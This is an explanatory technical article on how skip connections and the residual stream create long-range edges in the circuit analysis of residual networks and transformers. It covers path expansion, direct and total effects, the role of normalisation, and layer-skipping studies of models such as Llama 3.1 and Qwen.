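# Skip connections and long-range connections in the circuit analysis of deep networks

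## Residual connections, features and circuits

A residual connection, also called a skip connection, carries the input of one unit of a neural network past that unit unchanged and adds it to the unit's output. Transformers, the architecture behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a residual connection around every unit. Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs from its internal activations and learned parameters. Circuit analysts describe a computation as a graph of parts and the connections between them. In a network without residual connections, each unit's output replaces its input, so connections in this graph can run only from one layer to the next. Residual connections let a unit near the end of the network directly use what a unit near the start produced, so the analyst has to look for connections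 that span any number of layers.

### The strictly layered picture

A feedforward network passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. In a plain network of three layers, the output is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). The third layer receives only the second layer's output, so it can use a detail of the original image only if both earlier layers have passed that detail along.

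This arrangement fitted an older idea about vision. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trace it to research on the visual system, where neurons in early areas respond to edges and bars, those in deeper areas to basic shapes, and those in still deeper areas to whole objects. Designers of vision networks adopted the same scheme, and trained networks seemed to support it. Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet in 2014 and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to increasingly complex patterns in later ones, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

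Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) provided the most detailed support in *Zoom In*, which studied individual neurons of another image classifier, InceptionV1. They found curve detectors that combine simpler curve and line detectors from earlier layers, a dog-head detector that combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector that combines wheels and windows. Their method relied on the network's layered structure. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, so an analyst who understands both layers can try to interpret the weights between them.

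The assumption that each layer uses only the output of the layer just before it is true of a plain network but need not hold in a residual one. As Veit and colleagues point out, every block in a residual network receives a mixture of what all the earlier blocks produced. Only measurement can show how much trained networks use outputs from further back than the preceding block.

### The residual block

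Residual connections became widely used as a way to fix a training problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding layers to plain networks beyond a certain depth made them worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a plain 18-layer network had an error rate of 27.94%, and a 34-layer one had 28.54%. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also did worse on its training images.

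The finding is odd, because an equally good deep network must exist. An engineer could take the trained shallow network, insert extra layers that copy their input to their output, and obtain a deeper network with exactly the same behaviour. The training procedure failed to find anything as good. He and colleagues suspected that copying is hard to learn for a stack of non-linear layers, and they changed the task so that copying became the default. Their residual block computes

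y = x + f(x),

where f stands for two or three ordinary layers. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push the weights in f towards zero. The addition costs no extra parameters. With it, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network hardly changed, at 27.88%. The group went on to train a network of 152 layers on ImageNet.

Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, but it is less clear why. A common explanation is that the gradient, which carries the training signal, fades as it passes back through many layers, and skip connections give it a shorter path. He et al. thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to have caused the difficulty they saw in training plain networks, because those networks already used normalisation and their gradients had healthy sizes when checked. A year later, Veit et al. nonetheless credited the success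 of residual networks to short paths that avoid vanishing gradients. Circuit analysis can leave this question open, since a trained network can use the connections regardless of why they helped in training.

Skip connections are older than this work. Early multi-layer networks sometimes had a linear layer connecting the input directly to the output. Highway networks, which appeared at about the same time as the residual block, added a learned gate that could close the bypass. He and colleagues used no gate, so their bypass was always open. Their first design applied a ReLU after each addition, so an early block's output passed through a non-linear function at every later block. A subsequent version moved the ReLU inside f, leaving no non-linearity on the bypass.

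### Adding and concatenating

A network can also keep earlier activations available by concatenation, which places vectors end to end. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) uses this in DenseNet. Each layer in a DenseNet block receives the separate outputs of all the layers before it, which gives L(L+1)/2 direct connections among L layers, compared with L in a plain network. Layer inputs grow wider through the block, so if it starts with 16 channels and each layer adds 12, the tenth layer receives 124. *U-Net* (2015) uses concatenation more sparingly. It shrinks an image in stages, then enlarges it again to label its regions, and at each enlarging step it attaches the matching activations from the shrinking half.

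Concatenation and addition are more similar than they look. *ResNet or DenseNet?* (2020) shows that multiplying a concatenated vector by one weight matrix is the same as multiplying each piece by its own matrix and adding the results. For two earlier outputs a and b, a DenseNet layer therefore starts from W₁a + W₂b, while a residual block starts from W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, using the same matrix for both.

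In a DenseNet, the weights W₂ apply only to b, so the long-range connections are visible in the weights. A residual network adds the two terms together, and *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) notes that they cannot in general be recovered exactly from their sum. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the total at layer 20 alone what each block contributed. Most circuit analysis of residual networks begins by recording each block's output as the network runs, which makes the separate contributions available.

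### The transformer's residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector, its embedding. A series of layers then revises the vector at every token position. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Writing h for the vectors before the layer, Barez and colleagues give the standard form:

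h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Applying this from the first layer onwards shows that the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe a block as reading from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and writing to the stream when it adds its output. A block's output stays in the sum unless a later block writes something that cancels it.

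An attention block contains several heads. Each head computes how much weight to give to the current token and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back to the stream's width. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

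One connection in this design skips every block. The embedding is a term in the final sum, so it affects the logits directly. Elhage and colleagues found that this connection helps encode which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

In much writing about transformers, "long-range" refers to distance in the text, as when attention links a word to another hundreds of tokens earlier. In circuit analysis, it refers to distance in depth, where a later block uses what a non-adjacent earlier block wrote and the blocks between have not transformed it. If an attention head in layer 6 retrieves what layer 5 wrote at a position 400 tokens back, the connection is long-range only in the first sense, while an MLP in layer 30 that uses what layer 2 wrote at the same token has a long-range connection only in the second.

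The stream is a plain sum, but normalisation rescales it to a standard size before each block reads it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. How strongly a block receives an early output therefore depends on everything else in the stream. If later outputs double the stream's overall size, the early output arrives at half strength. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) fixes the divisor at the value it took when the model processed the prompt, which makes each block's contribution to the logits linear. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits normalisation from its equations for simplicity, as do many other papers.

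John Hewitt, in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that researchers infer too much from the additive form. A vector added at one layer changes what every later block computes, through normalisation and the non-linear functions inside the blocks, so the additive form does not guarantee what an intervention will do in later layers. Hewitt adds that any network's activations are trivially a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the others. The first point is correct, and it is why analysts need experiments as well as algebra. The second understates what the skip connection does, because a weight of one on an earlier output is what lets a much later block read it.

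### Features and superposition

Blocks usually write and read features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a curve at this angle". Olah and colleagues take features to be directions in activation space, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. Barez and colleagues also allow other geometric shapes, and they require that changing a feature changes the behaviour associated with it.

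Single neurons often make poor features. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The residual stream is likely to be crowded. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension could already have written to it. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, though, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons that respond to several features arose even when there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

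Crowding matters especially for long-range connections. When two features have overlapping directions, a block that reads one also picks up a little of the other, so parts of the network with unrelated functions may appear weakly connected.

### Circuits, direct effects and total effects

Olah and colleagues introduced "circuit" to mean a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. The term is now used somewhat more broadly, for a part of the network's computational graph that accounts for some behaviour. The nodes of a circuit are either features or components such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the connections through which one node influences another. In a plain network, edges can join only adjacent layers, whereas in a residual network a node can have an edge to any later node that can receive its output.

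To decide whether an edge belongs in the circuit, researchers change one node and observe the effect on another node or the output. McGrath and colleagues distinguish between total and direct effects. The total effect is the change when everything downstream can respond. The direct effect is the change when everything between the changed node and the observed node or output is held fixed. Suppose that block A adds 3 to the logit of the correct word, and that a later block B reads A's output and subtracts 1, but would add 1 without A. Removing A while holding B fixed lowers the logit by 3, which is the direct effect. Removing A and letting B respond lowers the logit from 2 to 1, so the total effect is 1.

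The gap also appears in a real language model with 7 billion parameters. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct and total effects on the model's preferred answer to factual prompts. The two measures disagreed in most layers, and for most prompts the total effect was smaller, although the researchers had expected it to be at least as large as the direct effect.

Analysing only neighbouring layers of a residual network can lead to two kinds of error. For example, layer 3 might write a feature into the residual stream marking the subject as plural, which layer 20 uses to choose a verb. An analyst who looks only at what layer 19 wrote will find nothing relevant and miss the connection from layer 3 to layer 20. An analyst who compares the whole stream from layer to layer will find the feature at every step and may draw a chain of sixteen intermediate stages, even though none of those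 layers contributed to it.

Ordinary interventions can still make an indirect effect look like a direct connection. The usual one, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two structures that it cannot distinguish. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, and B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Only the second contains an edge from A to C. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the influence of one attention head on another while letting the components between them change in response, and acknowledges that the score does not establish direct communication.

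The skip connection also makes it harder to attribute an effect to a single component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that every component in a transformer has a bypass around it, and that later non-linear steps combine the component's output with what the bypass carried. Inserting a component's altered activation into a normal run therefore measures something different from inserting its normal activation into an altered run. When GPT-2 medium had to name the indirect object of a sentence, the two procedures produced rankings of the attention heads with a correlation of only 0.15.

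## Listing the paths and edges that skip connections create

### Unrolling three blocks

Before testing which connections a trained network uses, an analyst needs a list of the ones it could use. For a residual network, that list follows from the block equation by repeated substitution. Veit and colleagues work through a network of three blocks. Write y₀ for the input and yᵢ for the running sum after block i, so that yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). The output is

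y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂).

Replacing y₂ with y₁ + f₂(y₁) gives

y₃ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁)),

and replacing y₁ with y₀ + f₁(y₀) gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

Each step is exact. The input y₀ appears eight times in the last line, once for each path through the network. A path runs from input to output and, at each block, either goes through the block or takes the skip connection around it. With two choices at each of n blocks, there are 2ⁿ paths. Veit and colleagues call this expansion the unraveled view. A plain network has only one path through its layers. There are many routes through its individual neurons, but they all have the same length.

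The last line has eight paths but is a sum of only four terms. Blocks 2 and 3 apply their functions to whole sums, so several paths merge inside them.

### Counting edges

Each path is a chain of edges. Block 1 has one incoming edge, from the input. Block 2 has two, from the input and block 1, and block i has i. The output adds up the input and all n blocks, so it has n + 1. The total is

1 + 2 + … + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

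compared with n + 1 edges in a plain chain.

| Network | Blocks | Edges in a plain chain | Edges with skip connections | Paths with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Two-layer transformer | 4 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| GPT-2 small | 24 | 25 | 325 | about 16.8 million |
| Veit and colleagues' image classifier | 54 | 55 | 1,540 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

In the 54-block network, 1,485 of the 1,540 possible edges (96%) jump over at least one block. An analyst who assumed the network was strictly layered would leave these edges out.

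The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the blocks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, expand the 15 edges of a two-layer transformer to 23. An attention block uses its input to compute queries and keys, which together determine how much weight each position gets, and values, which are the information it moves. Gibson and colleagues make the query and key computations separate nodes. They also split the second attention block's output into three parts, one for each earlier source, which is possible because the values pass through the block by a weighted sum. The query and key nodes together then have two incoming edges in the first layer and six in the second, the two MLP blocks have two and six respectively, and the output has seven.

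Their transformer learned to predict sequences of symbols generated by random processes. They tested each edge by replacing the vector it carried with an average. Early in training, when the model predicted only from how often each symbol had appeared, the circuit ran from the first attention block to the first MLP block, and from there to the output along an edge that skips both blocks of the second layer.

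Most circuit analysis of language models treats every attention head as a node, which makes the list much longer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer. Of these, 28,512 run between heads. The 12 layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each layer pair contains 144 pairs of heads, and the later head can receive the earlier one's output through three inputs (query, key and value). By the same rule, a model with 40 layers of 40 heads has about 3.88 million edges, the figure *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives for CodeLlama-13B. These counts ignore token positions, and giving each position its own nodes would multiply them.

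Recent papers still use the same graph. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small transformers into a simple programming language, connects each component to every earlier one that adds to the residual stream. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the idea to speech models. It calls the edges that appear when the deeper layers are unrolled "indirect", though they are usually called direct because no intermediate block transforms the signal.

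Edges are much easier to test than paths, because the number of edges grows with the square of the depth while the number of paths grows exponentially. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares three equivalent ways of drawing a transformer. In the ordinary drawing, changing a component's output changes what every later component receives. The "factorized" drawing has the edges counted above, so an analyst can change what one component receives from another and leave the rest alone. The "treeified" drawing separates every path from input to output. Miller and colleagues consider tests of individual paths often intractable and leave them out of their experiments.

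Listing skip connections separately is more than a choice of notation, because they change which functions a network can compute exactly, at least when its MLPs have no bias terms. Any block x + f(x) can be written as a single function g(x), and a chain of such functions has no skip connections, but g is usually not an ordinary MLP of the same width as f. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?* (Mijoski and Karbevski, 2026) proves that it never is for the gated MLPs common in current language models. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both shrink with the input, so halving a small input cuts the neuron's output to about a quarter, while the skip term only halves. With the older ReLU and GELU functions, an exact match is possible only for a vanishingly small set of weights. The proofs cover only exact equality, so a plain block could still come close.

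### Path lengths and the training gradient

Paths in a residual network differ in how many blocks they pass through. The number of paths through exactly k of n blocks is the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n − k)!). In the 54-block network, one path passes through every block and 54 pass through a single block, but more than 95% pass through between 19 and 35 blocks.

Veit and colleagues asked which path lengths carried the training signal. The gradient divides exactly into contributions from each path. The derivative of block i is I + Jᵢ, where I is the identity matrix and Jᵢ is the derivative of fᵢ at the input it received. The derivative of the whole network is the product of these factors. For three blocks, (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) expands into eight terms, one for each path.

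The researchers ran a batch of images forward through a trained network and picked k blocks at random. On the backward pass, they sent the gradient only through fᵢ in those blocks and only through the skip connection in all the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k and found that the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. They then multiplied the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length, and estimated that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

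To check this, they trained a new network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch, so a typical path passed through 11 or 12 blocks. Its error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, was 5.96%. The full network's error was 6.10%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that training did not need the long paths, but weaker evidence about what a trained network computes, since a path that carries little gradient can still affect the output. The estimate also adds up gradient sizes, even though gradients from different paths can point in opposite directions and cancel. Experiments on the forward pass, such as deleting layers, measure more directly how much later blocks depend on earlier ones.

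### Path expansion in attention-only transformers

The forward pass also splits exactly into paths in transformers that have attention blocks but no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues studied small models of this kind, and their equations leave out biases and normalisation. Let t be the tokens of a prompt, E the embedding matrix and U the unembedding matrix.

A model with no layers computes

logits = UEt.

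There is one path, and no information moves between positions, so such a model can at best learn how often each token follows another.

With one attention layer, let H stand for the combined action of its heads, which add their output to the stream:

logits = U(I + H)Et = UEt + UHEt.

If the layer has 12 heads, UHEt is a sum of 12 terms, which makes 13 paths including the direct one. Multiplying out the matrices for a single head gives a table showing how much each token, when the head attends to it, raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues could read particular behaviours from these tables and found that most heads in one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying earlier tokens. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

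A second layer adds another factor:

logits = U(I + H₂)(I + H₁)Et = UEt + UH₁Et + UH₂Et + UH₂H₁Et.

With two layers of 12 heads each, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through one head in each layer, or 169 in total. Each pair of heads in the last group acts like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back.

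These sums are exact only when the attention patterns, the weights each head gives to each position, are fixed. A head computes its pattern by comparing queries with keys and passing the scores through softmax, a non-linear function that turns them into positive weights adding to one. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording the patterns on the first run and imposing them on the second, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens.

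Fixing the attention patterns hides how the model computed them, which can be the most important part. Induction heads, the main mechanism in the two-layer model, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They can find the right position because a first-layer head has written into each position which token came before it. That information enters through the second-layer head's keys, so it affects the output by changing the pattern and does not appear as a separate term in the sum for the logits. The analyst can expand the attention scores before the softmax in a separate calculation. The query and the key each have 13 possible sources, which gives 169 terms for every second-layer head.

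Elhage and colleagues also measured how much paths of each length contributed. They fixed the attention patterns and ran the model without adding the heads' outputs to the stream, which left only the direct path. They saved those outputs and added them on the next run, which brought in the paths through one head, and further runs brought in longer paths. They measured each length's contribution by how much the model's predictions improved from one run to the next. Paths through two heads contributed little. The most important single-head paths went through the second layer, so they carried token information past the first layer unchanged, even though the first layer had helped to set the attention patterns. The researchers expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where there are far more of them.

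### Why the sum over paths is not exact in general

MLP blocks break the exact sum because, for a non-linear function f, f(a + b) does not usually equal f(a) + f(b). Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one earlier block and −2 from another. Its input and output are both 1. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately would give 3 and 0, for a total of 3. There is no correct way to divide the output of 1 between the two blocks. Removing the first block's contribution lowers the output by 1, while removing the second's raises it by 2.

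Every edge in the list still carries a well-defined vector, and the vectors entering a block still add up to its input. But a nonlinear block's output does not split this way, so the output of the three-block network cannot be written as a sum of eight separate terms, such as f₃(f₁(y₀)), unless every block is linear.

Path expansion is still useful between non-linear steps. Elhage and colleagues show that, for given attention patterns, the input to an MLP neuron in a one-layer model splits exactly into a part that comes directly from the current token and a part that comes through each head. The neurons of the last MLP block also affect the logits linearly, apart from the final normalisation. In a deep model, the analyst has to restart the expansion at every MLP. MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so the exact cases leave out much of the network.

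A sum over paths is possible in non-linear networks too, but its terms are less simple. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's output by a number λ and expand the network in powers of λ. For two blocks F₁ and F₂ and an input z, this gives

z + λF₁(z) + λF₂(z) + λ²F₂′(z)F₁(z) + …

The λ² term corresponds to the path through both blocks. It contains F₂′(z), the derivative of F₂ at the original input, multiplied by F₁(z), rather than F₂ applied to F₁'s output. This product measures how much F₂'s output would change if F₁'s output slightly shifted its input. Terms for longer paths involve higher derivatives and, as Dherin and Munn acknowledge, are much harder to interpret. Dherin and Munn present the expansion as an exact account of the older idea that a residual network is a collection of shallower ones. In an ordinary residual network, however, λ is 1,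 and the later terms are not guaranteed to be small enough to ignore. *Jet Expansions*, a method from 2024, uses a similar approach to extract statistics about short word sequences from a model's weights.

Dherin and Munn use their expansion mainly to explain a training problem. The number of terms grows as 2ⁿ, so a deep network's output can become extremely large unless something limits it. On CIFAR-10, they could train an unscaled residual network of 10 layers without normalisation, but not one of 100 or 1,000. When they set λ to 1/√n, the 100-layer network reached 89.0% accuracy, the same as with normalisation, and the 1,000-layer network reached 86.8%, compared with 88.3% with normalisation.

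### What normalisation does to the split

The normalisation step before each block is also non-linear. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which works like RMSNorm except that it first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and adds learned biases at the end. An analyst can fold everything into the neighbouring weight matrices except the division, because the divisor changes with the prompt and the position.

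The contributions add up again if the analyst fixes the divisor, as McGrath and colleagues do. Gibson and colleagues do the same in their edge tests by reusing the variance from the unaltered run. Elhage and colleagues describe normalisation as a variable reweighting of the paths, and point out that paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare because different divisors have scaled them.

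However, fixing the divisor leaves out a real influence, because each component weakly affects almost every later component through the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much this matters by removing the division from all four sizes of GPT-2. They fixed each divisor at its average value, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model briefly after each change so it could adapt. On a filtered collection of text, the prediction loss rose by between 0.03 and 0.10. For the largest model, it rose from 2.37 to 2.40.

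Removing LayerNorm mainly benefits direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, with the final divisor fixed at its recorded value. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the result of subtracting the component from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 small, the two differed on average by 49% of the typical effect. So in an ordinary model, a head's share of the sum can poorly predict the effect of removing that head, even if every other component's output is unchanged. In the model without LayerNorm, the two results were identical because the calculations are the same when the divisor is constant.

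The experiment also revealed neurons that act by changing LayerNorm's divisor. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP block, which have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally. Replacing three of these neurons' activations with their average values made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. An edge list that treats the divisors as fixed would miss most of these neurons' effect.

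The models without normalisation were overconfident, and the largest one made extremely bad predictions on a small number of unfiltered texts. They also differ from the original models, so a circuit found in one may not exist in quite the same form in the other. In a test on 480 prompts, removing LayerNorm also did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors in attribution patching probably come from the transformer's other non-linear steps.

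## Measuring which layers depend on which

A list of possible edges does not show which ones a trained network uses. Testing every edge individually takes a lot of compute, so researchers can begin by removing or altering whole layers and recording what changes elsewhere. This coarse survey can show which parts of the network depend on each other and how far apart they are, but it cannot identify a circuit.

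### Deleting and reordering blocks

In an early survey, Veit and colleagues deleted one layer or block at a time from two trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers, without retraining them. One was a plain 15-layer VGG network, with all its layers made equally wide so that any of them could be removed. The other was a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks. In the residual network, deleting block i means replacing yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) with yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁.

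Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its performance to chance, but deleting a single block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image, and deleting one of those had only a modest effect. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

The error rate rose gradually as the researchers removed more blocks, reaching around 20% with ten missing. It also rose smoothly as they scrambled the order further by swapping random pairs of blocks. They concluded that the paths through the network do not strongly depend on each other, and compared the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

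The contrast with VGG is less informative than it looks. Deleting a layer from a plain network gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training, whereas the next block in a residual network still receives the running sum with one term missing. The experiment shows that the classifier can usually do without any one term, but later blocks may still use that term when it is present.

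### Why a network can survive a deletion

Suppose that removing block A barely changes a network's accuracy. There are at least three possible explanations, which predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | Later blocks when A is missing | Cost of removing A and another block, B, together |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: A makes a small contribution that other blocks do not use | Write the same as before | About the sum of the two separate costs |
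| Redundancy: B already writes much the same thing as A | Write nearly the same as before | Much more than the sum |
| Repair: B changes its output to make up for the loss | B writes something different | Usually much more than the sum |

Accuracy after a single deletion cannot distinguish these cases. Repair occurs in language models, so a block that seems dispensable may be important whenever it is present.

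Removing several layers' outputs together can also raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. *Accordion* (2026) describes a language model that runs some of its layers twice. When the second-pass output of each repeated layer was removed on its own, the increases in prediction loss added up to 53.30 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a unit of information). Removing all the second-pass outputs together raised the loss by only 13.38 thousandths. This may be because the repeated layers depend on one another, so removing one layer's output already spoils much of what the others contribute.

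### Skipping and swapping layers in language models

Similar tests on language models gave similar results. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, except near the beginning and end of the network. The same paper reports that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although mathematical performance suffered. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sun and colleagues, in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found that on some tasks the middle layers could be skipped, reordered or run in parallel with limited damage.

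Tolerance for swapping has a simple algebraic explanation. Two neighbouring layers f and g turn a stream x into

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)),

and in the opposite order they produce

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)).

If neither of two adjacent layers f and g affects what the other writes, applying them to x in either order gives x + f(x) + g(x). So if a network still performs well after the two layers are swapped, that is evidence that they depend little on each other. The swap doesn't test long-range connections, because swapping layers 40 and 41, for example, leaves the outputs of layers 1 to 39 available to both.

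### Two measures of dependence

Csordás and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on every later one. Let hₗ be the residual stream entering layer l, and let cₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ be what the layer adds to it.

One of their tests skips an earlier layer s and lets the change propagate. The researchers run a prompt normally and record every cₗ. They then run it again with

h̄ₛ₊₁ = h̄ₛ,

where the bar marks values from the altered run. All later layers respond to the altered stream, and layer l now writes c̄ₗ. The effect of layer s on layer l is the relative change

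‖cₗ − c̄ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that layer l wrote exactly what it wrote before, and a value of 1 means that the change was as large as its original contribution.

The other test measures only the direct effect. It subtracts what layer s wrote from the input of a single later layer,

h̄ₗ = hₗ − cₛ,

runs layer l on this input, and computes the same ratio. The layers between s and l keep their original outputs. The formula printed in the paper subtracts hₛ, the whole stream before layer s, but the accompanying text describes subtracting only the layer's contribution. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, describe the test in the same way when they apply it to Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

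The skipping test measures a total effect, so the two tests disagree when one layer influences another only through the layers between them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports such a case. Changing the output of a model's first MLP block reduced how much a later attention head attended to a repeated word. Altering only the direct connection between the two produced none of the effect on attention and well under 0.1% of the effect on the logits. Drawing an edge from the MLP block to the head based on the total effect would therefore have been wrong.

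Both tests also have a variant for measuring effects on later tokens. The experimenters pick a position in the prompt, remove the layer's contribution only up to that position, and measure changes only after it. Any effect must then have passed between tokens through attention.

These measures are coarse because they treat everything a layer writes as one vector. A later layer might use a single feature from an earlier one, and removing that feature could change the answer while hardly changing the length of the later layer's output. Conversely, subtracting a very large contribution can change a later layer's output only because it changes the normalisation divisor.

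### Results in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás et al. ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They took the largest effect over all prompts and positions because a layer might be needed only occasionally.

When the researchers skipped a layer in the first half of the model, the outputs of many later layers changed substantially. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the layers after it much less. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the model's output. The researchers concluded that the late layers make adjustments that are important but mostly independent of each other.

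The two halves differed even more in their effect on later tokens. Skipping second-half layers at earlier positions barely affected the computation at later ones, apart from a few layers at the top. If late layers were computing intermediate results for the model to reuse, skipping them should have disrupted the computation at later tokens.

The researchers therefore think the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token. They checked this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. From around the middle of the model, the resulting predictions moved rapidly towards the final one. Around the same point, the layers' contributions became smaller relative to the stream and went from tending to oppose its current direction to tending to reinforce it.

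The direct test produced a more scattered pattern. Most pairs of layers interacted weakly, but a few interacted strongly, and the layers in those pairs were not necessarily close together. Some of the pairs that affected later text resembled induction heads. The strong interactions between distant layers are the survey's most important result for circuit analysis, because they are direct evidence that trained language models use connections across many layers. They do not show how much of the model's computation those connections carry.

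The skipping results were similar in the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and weaker but still present in the smaller Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers had little effect on each other across positions, and the model seemed to combine information from earlier text only from about layer 40. In the direct test, a single layer drew on the outputs of many previous layers at once. An analyst who followed only connections between neighbouring layers in such a model would miss much of what that layer uses.

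### Replications in other models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of these tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each model, layers in the second half had much less influence on later computation. They also estimated an "effective depth", the point at which a model switches from building its answer to refining it. Larger models had more layers before this point, but it came at about the same fraction of the total. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their layers per token.

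These estimates depend on the measure. For most models, the sign change in the layers' contributions puts the switch between 55% and 75% of the way through the model, while the logit lens usually puts it above 80%. In one small model, a logit-lens measure placed the effective depth at layer 20 for common-sense questions, layer 1 for grade-school mathematics and layer 24 for competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

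The pattern extends beyond text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping test to 26 protein language models from seven families. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Many of them fill in hidden amino acids anywhere in the sequence, so there is no "later text" on which to measure an effect. The researchers instead hid 15% of the sequence, skipped a layer at some positions, and measured the change at hidden positions where they had not skipped it.

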